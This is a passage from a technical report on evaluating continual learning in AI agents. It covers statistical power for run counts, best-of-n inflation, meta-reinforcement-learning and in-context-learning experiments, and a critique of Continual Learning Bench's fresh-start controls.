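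Making each run longer reduces the variation between runs less than it would if the test questions were independent. In *Retrieved but Not Delivered* (2026), which tests agents' memory for images, the standard deviation between runs was 8.0 points with 43 questions per run and 3.2 points with 4,870. With 4,870 independent questions, chance alone would give a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

The cluster bootstrap is a simple way to calculate error margins when task results within a run may depend on each other. With 20 runs, the analyst draws 20 at random with replacement, so some runs can appear more than once and others not at all, and takes every task result from each run drawn. The analyst then calculates the average gain, repeats the procedure several thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. Drawing whole runs preserves any dependence between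 their task results. This range describes the uncertainty for the tasks in the experiment, and drawing conclusions about new tasks requires resampling the tasks as well.

The method can't make up for having very few runs. Three runs can produce only ten different combinations, and the resulting uncertainty intervals tend to be too narrow. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa et al.) reports uncertainty intervals for its gains, and it is worth checking how many complete runs any such interval is based on.

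### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose an experimenter wants to detect a difference of $\Delta$ between two agents' average scores, and the standard deviation between runs is $\sigma$. The usual standard is a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning that the experiment will detect a real difference of that size 80% of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues give the number of runs per agent as

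$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The factor of 2 is there because the difference between two averages contains the noise of both. With a standard deviation of 5 points and a difference of 5 points, $n$ is 15.7, so the experiment needs 16 runs per agent, or 32 in all.

Now suppose the question is whether one agent gains 5 points more from experience than the other. The experiment has four arms, since each agent works both with experience and from a fresh start, and the quantity of interest is

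$(\text{new}_{\text{exp}} - \text{new}_{\text{fresh}}) - (\text{old}_{\text{exp}} - \text{old}_{\text{fresh}})$

The difference in learning between two agents contains the noise of four averages, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. Each arm now needs 32 runs, so the four arms need 128 in total. Finding out which agent learns more therefore takes four times as many runs as finding out which one scores higher.

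The number of runs needed depends heavily on the standard deviation. If it is 2.5 points instead of 5, the two experiments need only 8 and 32 runs. The fresh-start arms may also vary less than the others because they have no notes to carry the effects of a chance event into later tasks. If their standard deviation is 2.5 points and the arms with experience have one of 5, then 20 runs per arm are enough, or 80 in all.

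Pairing reduces the number further. The experimenter generates several task sequences, runs every arm on each of them, and analyses the differences within each sequence. If a sequence happens to be hard, it lowers all the scores and mostly cancels out. When the correlation between matched runs is $\rho$, the required number of runs is multiplied by $1 - \rho$:

| Correlation between matched runs | Difference in level: runs per agent (total) | Difference in gain: runs per arm (total) |
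|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 16 (32) | 32 (128) |
| 0.5 | 8 (16) | 16 (64) |
| 0.8 | 4 (8) | 7 (28) |

The smallest run counts are slightly too low because the formula treats the standard deviation as known. Estimating it from the data requires about two more runs per arm in the paired designs.

Pairing can make the estimated difference between two agents much more precise. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) ran several versions of an agent on the same 27 generated sequences of code-repair tasks, treating each complete sequence as one observation. A version that kept separate notes for each type of task averaged 0.848, and one that never updated its notes averaged 0.793. Their separate error margins were about ±0.023 and ±0.025. Treating the two results as independent would give a margin of ±0.034 for the difference, but pairing them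 by sequence reduced it to ±0.016. Without pairing, the same precision would have taken nearly five times as many sequences.

These margins imply a correlation of about 0.8 between the matched scores. Most experiments will probably have a lower correlation, because the agent with separate notes worked just like the other agent on any type of task it had no notes for yet. The correlation was only about 0.4 between two versions that both updated their notes, one with separate notes and one with a single shared set. Pairing is therefore likely to help less when comparing two learning agents.

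Pairing removes only the variation that the matched runs share. If every run uses the same fixed sequence of tasks, differences in task difficulty don't contribute to the standard deviation between runs, so pairing doesn't reduce it. Pairing can even increase the variation in the measured difference between two agents if the task order that suits one is bad for the other, as with the methods in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*.

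Experiments of this size are affordable with small models. Ye and colleagues spent about $25 on one run through all 812 WebArena tasks with GPT-5-mini, so 128 such runs would cost around $3,200. They did three runs per condition, and their 1.5-point gain in the default order was not statistically significant ($p = 0.23$). Three runs could easily miss an effect of that size, so the result does not show that memory had no effect.

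The formula also assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed. Bjarnason and colleagues found no significant departure from this in 11 of their 12 sets of runs, but their tasks were independent, and very long runs may behave differently. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), every model tested on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, had some runs that went badly off course. When a few runs fail this way and the rest go well, the average depends on how many happen to fail, so an experimenter should simulate the design with pilot data instead of relying on the formula.

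### The best of several attempts

In some experiments, an agent tries the same task repeatedly and researchers plot its best-so-far score, the highest it has reached up to each point. This score can never fall, and it rises with more attempts even if the agent learns nothing.

In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent, the model DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness, solved 34.4% of tasks in a single attempt and 52.9% at least once in five independent attempts. Every attempt started fresh, so the agent could not learn from one to the next, although the 18.5-point rise could be mistaken for a learning curve. The agent solved only 15.5% of tasks in all five attempts, so its success on many tasks depended on chance.

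The same happens with newer models and longer tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office work that often took more than 100 steps, restoring the software to its initial state before each attempt. For four models, the best of three attempts scored about 8 points higher than a single attempt.

This effect is larger for more variable agents. If scores on a task are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of ten independent attempts will be, on average, about 7.7 points above the mean. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it will be about 15 points above. An erratic agent can therefore seem to learn faster than a consistent one with the same mean score.

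The proper control is the best result from the same number of fresh starts. If DeepSWE-preview had kept notes between attempts and solved 55% of tasks at least once in five, its gain from experience would be about 2 points over five fresh starts, rather than the 21 points suggested by comparison with its first-attempt score. EdgeBench, a benchmark of extended work on single tasks, includes a restart control for this reason. When attempts differ in length, the control should also have the same total computing time, since an agent that restarts often may otherwise get more or fewer chances to succeed.

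## Experiments in meta-reinforcement learning and in-context learning

Repeated attempts at one task are also the standard test in meta-reinforcement learning, which trains agents to adapt quickly to new tasks. Researchers in this field deliberately build in the ability to learn, so they know which part of the agent should carry experience forward. They can clear that part, freeze it or feed it false information, and see how the score changes. Most of their agents are small neural networks that play simple games or control simulated robots, and the best-known experiments are several years old. Researchers have since run similar tests on language models.

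### Two ways to train an agent that adapts

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives rewards and adjusts its weights to get more reward, often over millions of steps. Meta-RL uses this slow process as an outer loop to train a faster inner loop, which adapts to each new task. Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot chef that trains in many kitchens so that it can quickly learn where the pots and spices are in a new one. This takes more training than learning to cook in one kitchen, but the training only has to happen once.

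*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) puts the inner loop inside a recurrent neural network, which updates a memory called the hidden state at every step. The network receives its current observation, its previous action, the reward that followed, and a flag marking the end of an attempt. The hidden state carries over between attempts at the same task and starts empty on each new task. The outer loop adjusts the weights to maximise the total reward over all attempts at a task, so the network can benefit from using an early attempt to explore. After training, the weights stay fixed and all further learning happens in the hidden state, much as a language model with frozen weights learns within its context window.

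On simple bandit problems, the trained network did about as well as hand-designed methods. But with 50 options and 500 choices, it collected an average reward of 439, compared with 464 for a near-optimal method called the Gittins index. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins choices, and it matched the Gittins score. The network could therefore represent the better strategy, but training in the outer loop had not produced it. When an agent learns poorly from experience, the cause may be its training rather than the size or design of its memory.

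*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017) introduced a different method, MAML, in which the inner loop changes the weights. The outer loop looks for a set of starting weights $\theta$ from which a few steps of ordinary training on a new task make rapid progress. One inner step on task $i$ gives

$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)$

where $L_i$ is the error on a few examples from the task and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. The outer loop then changes $\theta$ to reduce the error of the adapted weights on other examples from the same tasks:

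$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i^{\text{new}}(\theta_i')$

This second formula scores $\theta$ only on how well the network performs after it adapts. In principle, $\theta$ could do badly on every task before adaptation and still be an excellent starting point, so an agent with a low start level may still have gained a great deal from training before deployment.

### Scoring repeated attempts

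Some papers call one attempt an episode and a series of them a trial, while others use the words the other way round. Whatever the name, the first attempt begins with an empty memory, so its average score (the zero-shot return) is the start level. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, describe two ways to score what follows. An experimenter can add up the rewards from the first $k$ attempts, or allow $k$ free attempts for exploration and score only the next one. Beck and colleagues cover both with one objective, which in simplified form is

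$J = E\left[\sum_{n=K+1}^{H} G_n\right]$

Here $G_n$ is the reward in attempt $n$, $H$ is the number of attempts, and $K$ is the number of free attempts. If $K$ is above zero, the agent may use its first attempt to explore, and the reward from that attempt will then underestimate the agent's start level.

Duan and colleagues measured how many steps their agent took to find a target in a maze. They trained it on small mazes with two attempts at each, then tested it on new mazes with five attempts at each.

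| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in small mazes | 52.4 | 39.1 | 42.6 | 43.5 | 43.9 |
| Steps in large mazes | 180.1 | 151.8 | 169.3 | 162.3 | 169.3 |

The maze and target stay the same across attempts, so the agent's improvement can't be due to an easier task. The first attempt also serves as a fresh-start control, because clearing the agent's memory before the second attempt would return it to its initial state. In small mazes, experience therefore saved about 13 steps, or 25%. The agent lost some of this gain from the third attempt onwards, which it had never encountered in training. The figures somewhat overstate the method's typical performance, because they come from the best of several training runs and the runs varied greatly.

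Comparing agents that have had different training requires more than one number. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, list five measures for comparing an agent that trained on other tasks first with one that did not. Jumpstart is the difference in their start levels, and asymptotic performance compares the scores they finally settle at. Total reward is the area under the learning curve. The transfer ratio is the increase in total reward divided by the total without the earlier training, and time to threshold is how long an agent takes to reach a chosen score. In this invented example, two agents benefit from earlier training in different ways:

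| Score on attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier training | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 200 |
| Better start | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 250 |
| Faster learning | 20 | 40 | 50 | 65 | 75 | 250 |

Both trained agents have the same total reward and transfer ratio (0.25), and both reach a score of 50 on the third attempt. Only the jumpstart (20 points versus 0) and the final score (60 versus 75) distinguish them. Taylor and Stone recommend using several measures together. They point out that jumpstart does not measure learning on the new task, and that the transfer ratio changes if every score rises by a constant. Adding 10 points to each score in the table would lower the ratio from 0.25 to 0.20.

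### Reused features and new learning

A network trained with MAML adapts to a new task after seeing a handful of examples. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019), Raghu, Raghu and colleagues asked whether this is because its starting weights are easy to change or because they already contain what the new task needs. In their main test, the network sorted pictures into five categories it had not seen in training, given one or five labelled examples of each. They distinguished the final layer, which assigns the labels, from the earlier layers, which extract features such as shapes and textures.

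| What adapts to the new task | One example per category | Five examples per category |
|---|---|---|
| The whole network | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| Only the final layer | 46.3% | 61.0% |
| No weights at all | 48.0% | 62.2% |

Freezing everything except the final layer lowered accuracy by 0.6 points with one example and 2.1 with five. For the last row, Raghu and colleagues trained a network in which only the final layer adapted, then removed that layer. They classified each new picture by how closely its features resembled those of the labelled examples. This worked about as well as adapting the whole network. They also found that the features hardly changed during adaptation, and concluded that MAML works mainly by reusing features the network already has.

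With one example per category, experience improved accuracy by about 27 points, so the benefit did not come from the starting prior alone. Without any labelled examples, the network would have been right 20% of the time, because the assignment of categories to labels changes from task to task and the network cannot learn it in training. Even the version with no weight changes needs the examples for its comparisons. The freezing experiment shows that the network used the examples to connect labels with existing features and did not need to build new ones.

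The effects of training and experience aren't additive here. Raghu and colleagues also tried the comparison method with an untrained network that had random features, and it scored 32.9% with one example. Examples alone thus raised the score about 13 points above chance, and trained features added another 15. But the trained features would not have raised the score without the examples. Much of what an agent brings with it may likewise have no effect on its start level and appear only once the agent has some experience to apply it to.

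Whether old features are enough also depends on how new the task is. *Meta-ticket* (2022) describes results for BOIL, a method that adapts the earlier layers but not the final one. When the training and test pictures came from different datasets, BOIL did better than both MAML and its variant that adapts only the final layer. In Raghu and colleagues' experiments, the new categories came from the same dataset as the old ones, which favours reuse.

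### Agents that failed to learn from experience

Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022) argue in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* that most meta-RL tests made adaptation look easier than it is because they used variations of one task, such as running with more or less friction. They trained agents on up to 10,000 levels of the platform game Coinrun and tested them on 20 new levels, with 2 million steps of play on each. The RL² agent, which could adapt only through its hidden state, did not improve. The best agent had trained on all the training levels together and then continued ordinary training on each new level.

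A performance ceiling did not cause the RL² agent's flat curve, because the other agent improved on the same levels. The experiment does not show that a good start beats learning, because continued training, or fine-tuning, is itself learning from experience. In this experiment, learning through the weights worked, while learning through the hidden state did not.

Mandi and colleagues also tested agents on tasks with a simulated robot arm. PEARL, a method that infers the task from recent experience, did much worse than fine-tuning. They suspect that the training tasks looked so different that PEARL could tell them apart by sight and never had to learn to infer them from experience. If they are right, training on a wide variety of tasks teaches an agent to learn only when some of the tasks look alike and the agent has to tell them apart through experience.

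Wang, King and colleagues (2021) built *Alchemy*, a game with this property. The player dips stones into coloured potions to make the stones more valuable, then drops them into a cauldron for points. Hidden rules determine the potions' effects. These rules stay the same for ten attempts and then change, and there are 167,424 possible sets. Some regularities never change, such as red and green potions having opposite effects, and an agent can learn these in training.

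Because the researchers wrote the rules, they could calculate how well an ideal learner would do. Such a learner starts with every possible set of rules, eliminates those that conflict with what it observes, and chooses the best action given the sets that remain.

| Player | Average score over ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Knows the hidden rules from the start | 288.5 |
| Ideal learner | 284.4 |
| Best trained agent | 156.2 |
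| Uses potions at random, without memory | 145.7 |

The best trained agent closed only 8% of the performance gap between the random player and the ideal learner. Removing the graphics and movement from the game made no difference, so trouble seeing or handling the objects did not explain the result. The ideal learner used fewer potions on its last attempt than on its first, but the trained agent did not. The trained agent's actions had revealed enough for an ideal observer to work out the rules, but it failed to use this information.

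Wang and colleagues then gave the agent help to see where it was failing. When they told it the rules in the simplified game, it scored almost as well as the ideal learner. It also did much better when they gave it only a list of the rules still consistent with the evidence. The agent could therefore use the right conclusions but couldn't work them out from the evidence itself. After they added a training exercise that required it to report which stones and potions were present, it came close to the ideal score in the simplified game without any help during the test. As in the bandit experiment, better training fixed an apparent inability to learn.

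*Alchemy* also shows why a flat score is weak evidence against learning. The ideal learner learns most of what it needs within the first attempt, so it scored only about 4 points less over ten attempts than a player who knew the rules from the start. Even if it lost all 4 points on the first attempt, its score would rise only from about 25 on that attempt to about 29 on later ones. The number of potions it uses is a more sensitive sign of learning. The random player is also an imperfect baseline, because an agent that beats it may just have a better fixed strategy. Only clearing the agent's memory between attempts would show how much it had learned.

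### Larger agents and the results of 2026

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent was much more successful. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes its training in a 3D world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks, many with hidden rules about which objects combine to make new ones. The agent's memory used a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Training favoured tasks that were neither too hard for the agent nor already mastered. The agent kept its memory across repeated attempts at a task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and started each new task with its memory empty.

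On unfamiliar, hand-designed tasks, the agent typically explored at first, then found a solution and improved it. It adapted about as quickly as trained human players. Since every attempt at a task had the same layout and the weights did not change, rising scores are good evidence that the agent learned from experience. It may have learned something quite specific, because remembering a successful sequence of moves is enough when the same task repeats. The agent's memory did not carry over between tasks, so the experiment does not show whether experience on one task would help with the next.

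A study from 2026 applies a freezing test to a newer design. Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *METTA*, built an agent whose memory is a small network that trains itself at every step while the agent acts. A separate mechanism passes summaries from one attempt to the next. They switched off the step-by-step training, kept the summaries, and compared results on three tests:

- In mazes where the only reward was at a hidden goal, success fell sharply.
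- On robot-arm tasks of several kinds where the agent could see the goal, there was little difference.
- On a pushing task with a hidden goal, the agent did much worse on its first attempt. It improved with further attempts but was still behind the full version after 25.

The same part of the design was therefore essential or nearly useless, depending on whether the agent had anything to find out. Najar and colleagues also report success rates above 50% on kinds of robot-arm task that the agent had never trained on, far better than RL², and suggest that the agent's adaptive memory is responsible. But the goals in those tasks were visible, and switching off the memory's training made little difference when the agent had trained on ten kinds of task. The success may owe more to what the agent learned before the test, or to the summaries, than to the step-by-step learning.

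Adaptation has long been weakest on tasks outside the range of an agent's training. *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) measured the gap between an adapted agent's reward and the best possible reward on each task, because raw rewards are misleading when some tasks offer more than others. For a simulated four-legged robot, the gap was larger at high target speeds than at low ones.

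Grigsby and colleagues found a more extreme case. They trained agents to control 10,000 simulated walking bodies, always rewarding them for walking forward, then rewarded them for walking backward or crouching instead. A standard meta-RL agent did not adapt to the new rewards. It had learned to adapt to unfamiliar bodies, but it had not learned to use the reward to identify the task, because the task never changed during training.

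Their own agent, MetaBFM, also practises a wide range of behaviour without any reward. At test time, it can estimate which features of a situation the rewards depend on and choose a behaviour to match. On the new objectives, it kept improving well beyond the two attempts per body that it had in training. Following the trained reward directly worked noticeably better on the familiar walking task but was of little use on the new objectives. The agent can switch between the two modes without changing its weights, so the experiment comes close to comparing a strong prior (the trained reward) with a more flexible one inside a single agent.

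In 2022, memory-based adaptation appeared to fail on truly new tasks. These results have changed that view, but they conflict with each other. MetaBFM failed in both modes on five kinds of robot-arm task it had not trained on, while METTA succeeded in more than half of its attempts at held-out tasks from the same family of benchmarks. The two studies used different training and test conditions, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from how the agents learn.

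### Labels that contradict what a language model knows

Language models develop the ability to learn from examples in a prompt through ordinary training on text, without anyone designing an inner loop. In *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) warn that without precise definitions and measures, it is hard to tell whether such abilities are genuine meta-learning. The model may learn something from the examples, or it may only use them to select a skill it already has.

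Researchers have tried to separate learning during deployment from better starting ability by changing the labels on the examples in a prompt. Suppose a prompt contains several film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, followed by a new review for the model to label. The table compares two imaginary models when positive and negative reviews are equally common. One already judges reviews perfectly and uses the examples only to recognise the task. The other knows nothing about reviews but learns perfectly from the examples. Accuracy is how often a model's label matches the real opinion in the review.

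| Labels on the examples | Only recognises the task | Only learns from the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Random | 100% | 50% |
| Flipped | 100% | 0% |
| Meaningless symbols | 50% | 100% |

With correct labels, the models are indistinguishable. With flipped labels, the learner gets everything wrong by the normal standard because it has learned the reversed rule. With meaningless symbols, such as "foo" for positive and "bar" for negative, the first model has to guess which is which. (A correct answer in that row means using the symbol that the examples attach to that opinion.)

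Min and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that replacing the correct labels in the prompt's examples with random ones barely reduced accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks, for models that included GPT-3. It mattered more that the examples showed the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format of an answer. The examples still improved the models' scores, so the models did gain from experience, but mostly by identifying the task rather than learning how to do it.

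In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels in the examples and found that small models mostly kept to the usual meanings, while large ones increasingly followed the examples. Large models were also better at learning from meaningless labels. Training models to follow instructions improved their ability to learn new labels, but it strengthened their reliance on what they already knew even more.

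*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan et al., 2023) measured task recognition with random labels and task learning with abstract symbols. Recognition alone gave better results than chance but improved little with larger models or more examples, while task learning improved with both. This difference is useful for forecasting how long an agent will keep improving in a new workplace. If its first few tasks help only by showing it what kind of work it is doing, its gain should level off early, but if it is learning new rules, more experience should continue to help.

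Prompts have since come to include far more examples. Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, gave models hundreds or thousands of examples and found that this could override biases from training that a few examples could not. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested models on a large set of tasks while controlling for memorisation and wording, and concluded that they do learn from examples but generalise only to a limited extent to unseen tasks. The claim that labels hardly matter therefore no longer holds in general. It described particular models with short prompts, and the balance between prior knowledge and evidence has changed with model size and prompt length. The old percentages are therefore not a reliable guide to how an agent built on a 2026 model will behave.

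A model that sticks to its prior when labels are flipped may still be learning. Suppose it starts with odds of 999 to 1 that the labels have their usual meaning, and expects one label in ten to be a mistake. Each flipped example is then nine times as likely if the whole set is flipped than if it is not, so an ideal reasoner would change its mind after four examples. If it expected four labels in ten to be mistakes, each example would multiply the odds by only 1.5, and it would need 18. In an experiment with eight examples, only the first reasoner would appear to learn, although both use the evidence perfectly. Testing several prompt lengths helps to avoid mistaking a strong prior or an expectation of noisy labels for a failure to learn.

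To follow flipped labels, a model only has to learn from the examples that the labels are reversed, which is a single bit of information. Its ability to tell a good review from a bad one came from training, so following flipped labels doesn't show that it has learned to do the task from scratch. Learning an unfamiliar way of sorting the reviews would be much stronger evidence.

### What resetting, freezing and flipping establish

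Clearing an agent's memory, as in the fresh-start control, is the most direct of these tests of whether the agent improved during deployment. The test is also fair, because the agent began every training task with an empty memory. But it cannot show whether the agent learned a new rule or only recognised a familiar kind of task.

Freezing part of an agent tests whether that part has to change. If the score holds up, the agent may still be learning somewhere else. Raghu and colleagues' networks did this by comparing new pictures with labelled ones. This matters for language-model agents, whose weights are normally frozen. If the score falls, the agent may have lost the ability to learn, or it may do badly because it wasn't trained with that part frozen. To separate these causes, Raghu and colleagues also trained networks in which only the final layer adapted from the start of training. These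 scored 46.7% and 61.5%, close to the results from freezing a finished network, so the freezing itself had done little damage.

Flipping labels or rewards tests whether an agent follows the evidence when it conflicts with its prior. This is useful for agents that will work somewhere with unusual rules, but it does not measure how much an agent improves during an ordinary deployment, where its prior is mostly right.

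An experimenter can get some of the benefits of random labels by testing a working agent with another deployment's experience. Suppose an agent scores 50 from a fresh start, 58 with notes from a similar job at a different company, and 70 with its own notes. About 8 of the 20 points it gained would then come from things useful at either company, such as knowing what kind of work to expect, and 12 from what it learned about its own company. The 12 could be too high, because the other company's notes might contain rules that are wrong here and lower the score of 58. Rerunning the test without those rules would show how much they lower it.

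## Benchmarks that run the same agent with and without its experience

Several benchmarks published in 2026 apply the fresh-start control to agents built on current language models. One of the most detailed is Continual Learning Bench, which Asawa and colleagues released in June. It lists each system's score and gain on every task, so readers can subtract the gain from the score to get the fresh-start score and check how far to trust the gain.

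### Tasks with something to learn

A task must meet three criteria to enter the benchmark. Every system must start well below the maximum score. The problems must share a hidden structure that an agent can discover but could not know from its training. Early problems must also produce observations, such as error messages or failed tests, that help with later ones. Two or three experts in the field then judge whether the task is realistic and whether experience should measurably help. Problems from an ordinary benchmark would not qualify, because designers normally choose them to be diverse and independent.

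| Task | Problems | What an agent can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels exist, including silent ones |
| Software repair | 19 | Layout and test commands of two code projects |
| Disease studies | 20 | Which patient traits predict survival |
| Database questions | 40 | Names, units and quirks of the tables |
| Poker | 120 | The fixed strategy of each opponent |
| Sales forecasting | 12 | Growth rates and the effects of price |

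Conditions also change partway through, which Asawa and colleagues call drift. After question 20 in the database task, a new column holds the updated electronics prices, but the old column remains. An agent that relies on its earlier notes will keep reading the wrong prices. In the radio monitoring task, conditions only seem to drift, because more transmitters become active over time but the full set of channels never changes.

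Asawa and colleagues use these changes to split each system's gain into two parts. One part is the gain on the first problem under each new set of conditions, where the agent has only older experience to use, and the other is the gain on all the remaining problems. The split is useful, but the first part is based on very little data. It includes the first problem of the whole run, when the agent has no experience, so in the database task it depends entirely on the one question that follows the change.

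The benchmark reports two main figures for each system. One is normalised gain. The other is normalised reward, which has the same form but replaces the system's own fresh-start score with a reference score. With $\bar r_{\text{exp}}$ for the average score with experience and $r_{\max}$ for the maximum,

$\text{normalised reward} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{exp}} - r_{\text{ref}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{ref}}}$

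Here $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the fresh-start score of one fixed system, GPT-5.4 with its full conversation history. Normalised reward compares every system with this score, while normalised gain compares a system with itself.

### A worked example from poker

In the poker task, an agent plays 120 hands of Texas Hold'em against one opponent at a time. One opponent calls every bet, one folds unless its hand is strong, and one bets aggressively early in a hand and then becomes cautious. Each follows fixed rules, and two of them return later in the run. Both players' chips reset before every hand, so an agent can carry forward only what it has learned about its opponents.

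The table gives total winnings in multiples of the big blind, a compulsory bet. A "full context" agent keeps the whole conversation, and a "notepad" agent keeps notes that it rewrites as it goes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, automatically shortens the conversation when it grows too long.

| Agent | With experience | From a fresh start | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 343.0 | 284.5 | 58.5 |
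| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full context | 339.9 | 316.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, notepad | 115.4 | 317.0 | −201.6 |
| GPT-5.4, full context | 95.8 | 133.6 | −37.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full context | 76.4 | 43.5 | 32.9 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with full context won 339.9 big blinds, more than three times as much as GPT-5.4, but little of that came from learning how its opponents played. It needed no experience to win 316.7 of them, or 93%. Asawa and colleagues estimate that an expert who knew every opponent's strategy from the first hand would win about 1,139, so Sonnet's gain of 23.2 from experience was only 3% of the possible improvement.

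The same model with a notepad won nearly two thirds less when it kept its experience than when it started each hand fresh, but it still finished fifth of the twelve systems because its starting level was so high. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the third-lowest winnings but the second-highest gain from experience.

In radio monitoring, by contrast, all twelve systems have the same fresh-start total (score minus gain), about 19.8 out of 90, so ranking them by score gives the same order as ranking them by gain. GPT-5.4 with full context came first by both, with a total score of 46.2. The fresh-start totals are probably equal because a fresh agent can do little more than copy down the signals in the current scan, which any of these models can do. An ordinary leaderboard does measure learning when a task depends this heavily on information from earlier problems.

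### Where reward and gain disagree

The main results are averages over all six tasks. Mem0 is a memory system that extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step. ACE keeps a playbook that it updates after every problem. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.

| System | Normalised reward (%) | Normalised gain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full context | 22.3 ± 4.1 | 25.4 ± 3.6 |
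| GPT-5.4, full context | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 19.0 ± 7.1 | 23.9 ± 5.7 |
| GPT-5.4, Mem0 | 15.1 ± 6.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, full context | 10.2 ± 4.4 | 19.5 ± 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4, notepad | 8.0 ± 3.3 | 7.8 ± 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, full context | 8.0 ± 4.7 | 16.4 ± 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 6.6 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.4, ACE | 4.6 ± 2.7 | 8.6 ± 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, notepad | 3.5 ± 5.7 | 18.2 ± 3.4 |
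| Gemini 3.1 Pro, notepad | −0.2 ± 3.4 | 9.4 ± 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full context | −5.6 ± 4.1 | 6.2 ± 3.8 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the conversation in context works better than dedicated memory systems. The GPT-5.4 results support this for ACE and the notepad, but not for Mem0, which had the same gain as full context at the same cost. ACE cost more than three times as much per run as full context and gained less than half as much.

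The two rankings agree at the top and bottom of the table and disagree most about the notepad systems. GPT-5.4 with a notepad is sixth by reward and eleventh by gain, while Sonnet with a notepad is tenth by reward and sixth by gain. Calculating normalised gain for each task from the published totals shows where these averages come from:

| Task | Sonnet 4.6, full context | Sonnet 4.6, notepad | GPT-5.4, notepad |
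|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 24% | 23% | 17% |
| Software repair | 23% | 8% | 6% |
| Disease studies | 7% | 16% | −48% |
| Database questions | 25% | 11% | 19% |
| Poker | 3% | −25% | 0% |
| Sales forecasting | 71% | 75% | 53% |
| Average | 25.4% | 18.2% | 7.8% |

The best average of 25.4% combines a very large gain in sales forecasting with modest or negligible gains elsewhere, so it is a poor guide to how much an agent would gain in any particular job.

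The last two columns also show that Sonnet's ten-point lead over GPT-5.4 with the notepad comes entirely from the disease studies. The lead looked secure from the margins of error, but without that task Sonnet would average 18.6% and GPT-5.4 19.0%.

In the disease studies, an agent estimates survival rates for 36 groups of patients from a series of biased studies, and its score is negative if it does worse than a simple baseline. Sonnet with a notepad had the lowest total of the twelve systems (−0.78) but the highest gain (0.80), because its fresh-start total was −1.58. The same model's fresh-start total with the full-context harness was 0.58, and measured against that, the notepad agent's gain would have been a loss of 1.36. GPT-5.4 with a notepad had a fresh-start total of 1.38, higher than any system achieved with experience. Fresh-start totals may differ between harnesses because the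 notepad helps or hurts within a single study, or because of luck, and one control run is not enough to tell which.

### How far to trust the control

Each system except Codex worked through every task five times with experience, but only once from a fresh start. Asawa and colleagues justify the single run by noting that the order of the problems doesn't affect an agent without memory, but such an agent's answers still vary from run to run. The standard error reported for each task's gain is the same as the one for its reward, so it leaves out the variation in fresh-start runs.

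If a single run has a standard deviation of $s$, with or without experience, the average of five runs with experience has a variance of $s^2/5$, and the single control run adds $s^2$. The variance of the gain is therefore $6s^2/5$, six times the published figure, so the correct standard error is about 2.4 times as large. For Sonnet with full context in poker, the published gain of 23.2 ± 19.5 would become 23.2 ± 48. The notepad agent's loss of 201.6 would have a margin of about ±73 instead of ±30, and would still be hard to attribute to chance.

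This correction is probably too large, since runs without carried state tend to vary less. The control has almost no noise in radio monitoring, as the twelve identical totals show. The noise could be substantial in poker, where the five GPT-5.4 systems had fresh-start totals ranging from 64.5 to 141.9. It is unclear how much of that range comes from the harnesses rather than luck. Repeating the control would answer this, and would be a much easier improvement than adding new tasks.

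The database task has a different problem. Its score is the fraction of the query budget left unused, which is meant to measure efficiency, but an agent scores zero if it answers incorrectly or runs out of queries. Asawa and colleagues observed that the agent often scored zero when it started fresh but not when it had experience, and they attribute the gain to these failures of the fresh agent rather than to improvement by the experienced one.

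An agent that always uses 12 of its 15 queries would earn 0.2 for each correct answer. If experience raises its accuracy from 50% to 100%, its average score doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, even though it uses just as many queries. Users might care more about this gain than about efficiency, but it is a different kind of learning from the one the score appears to measure. Reporting accuracy and query counts separately would distinguish the two.

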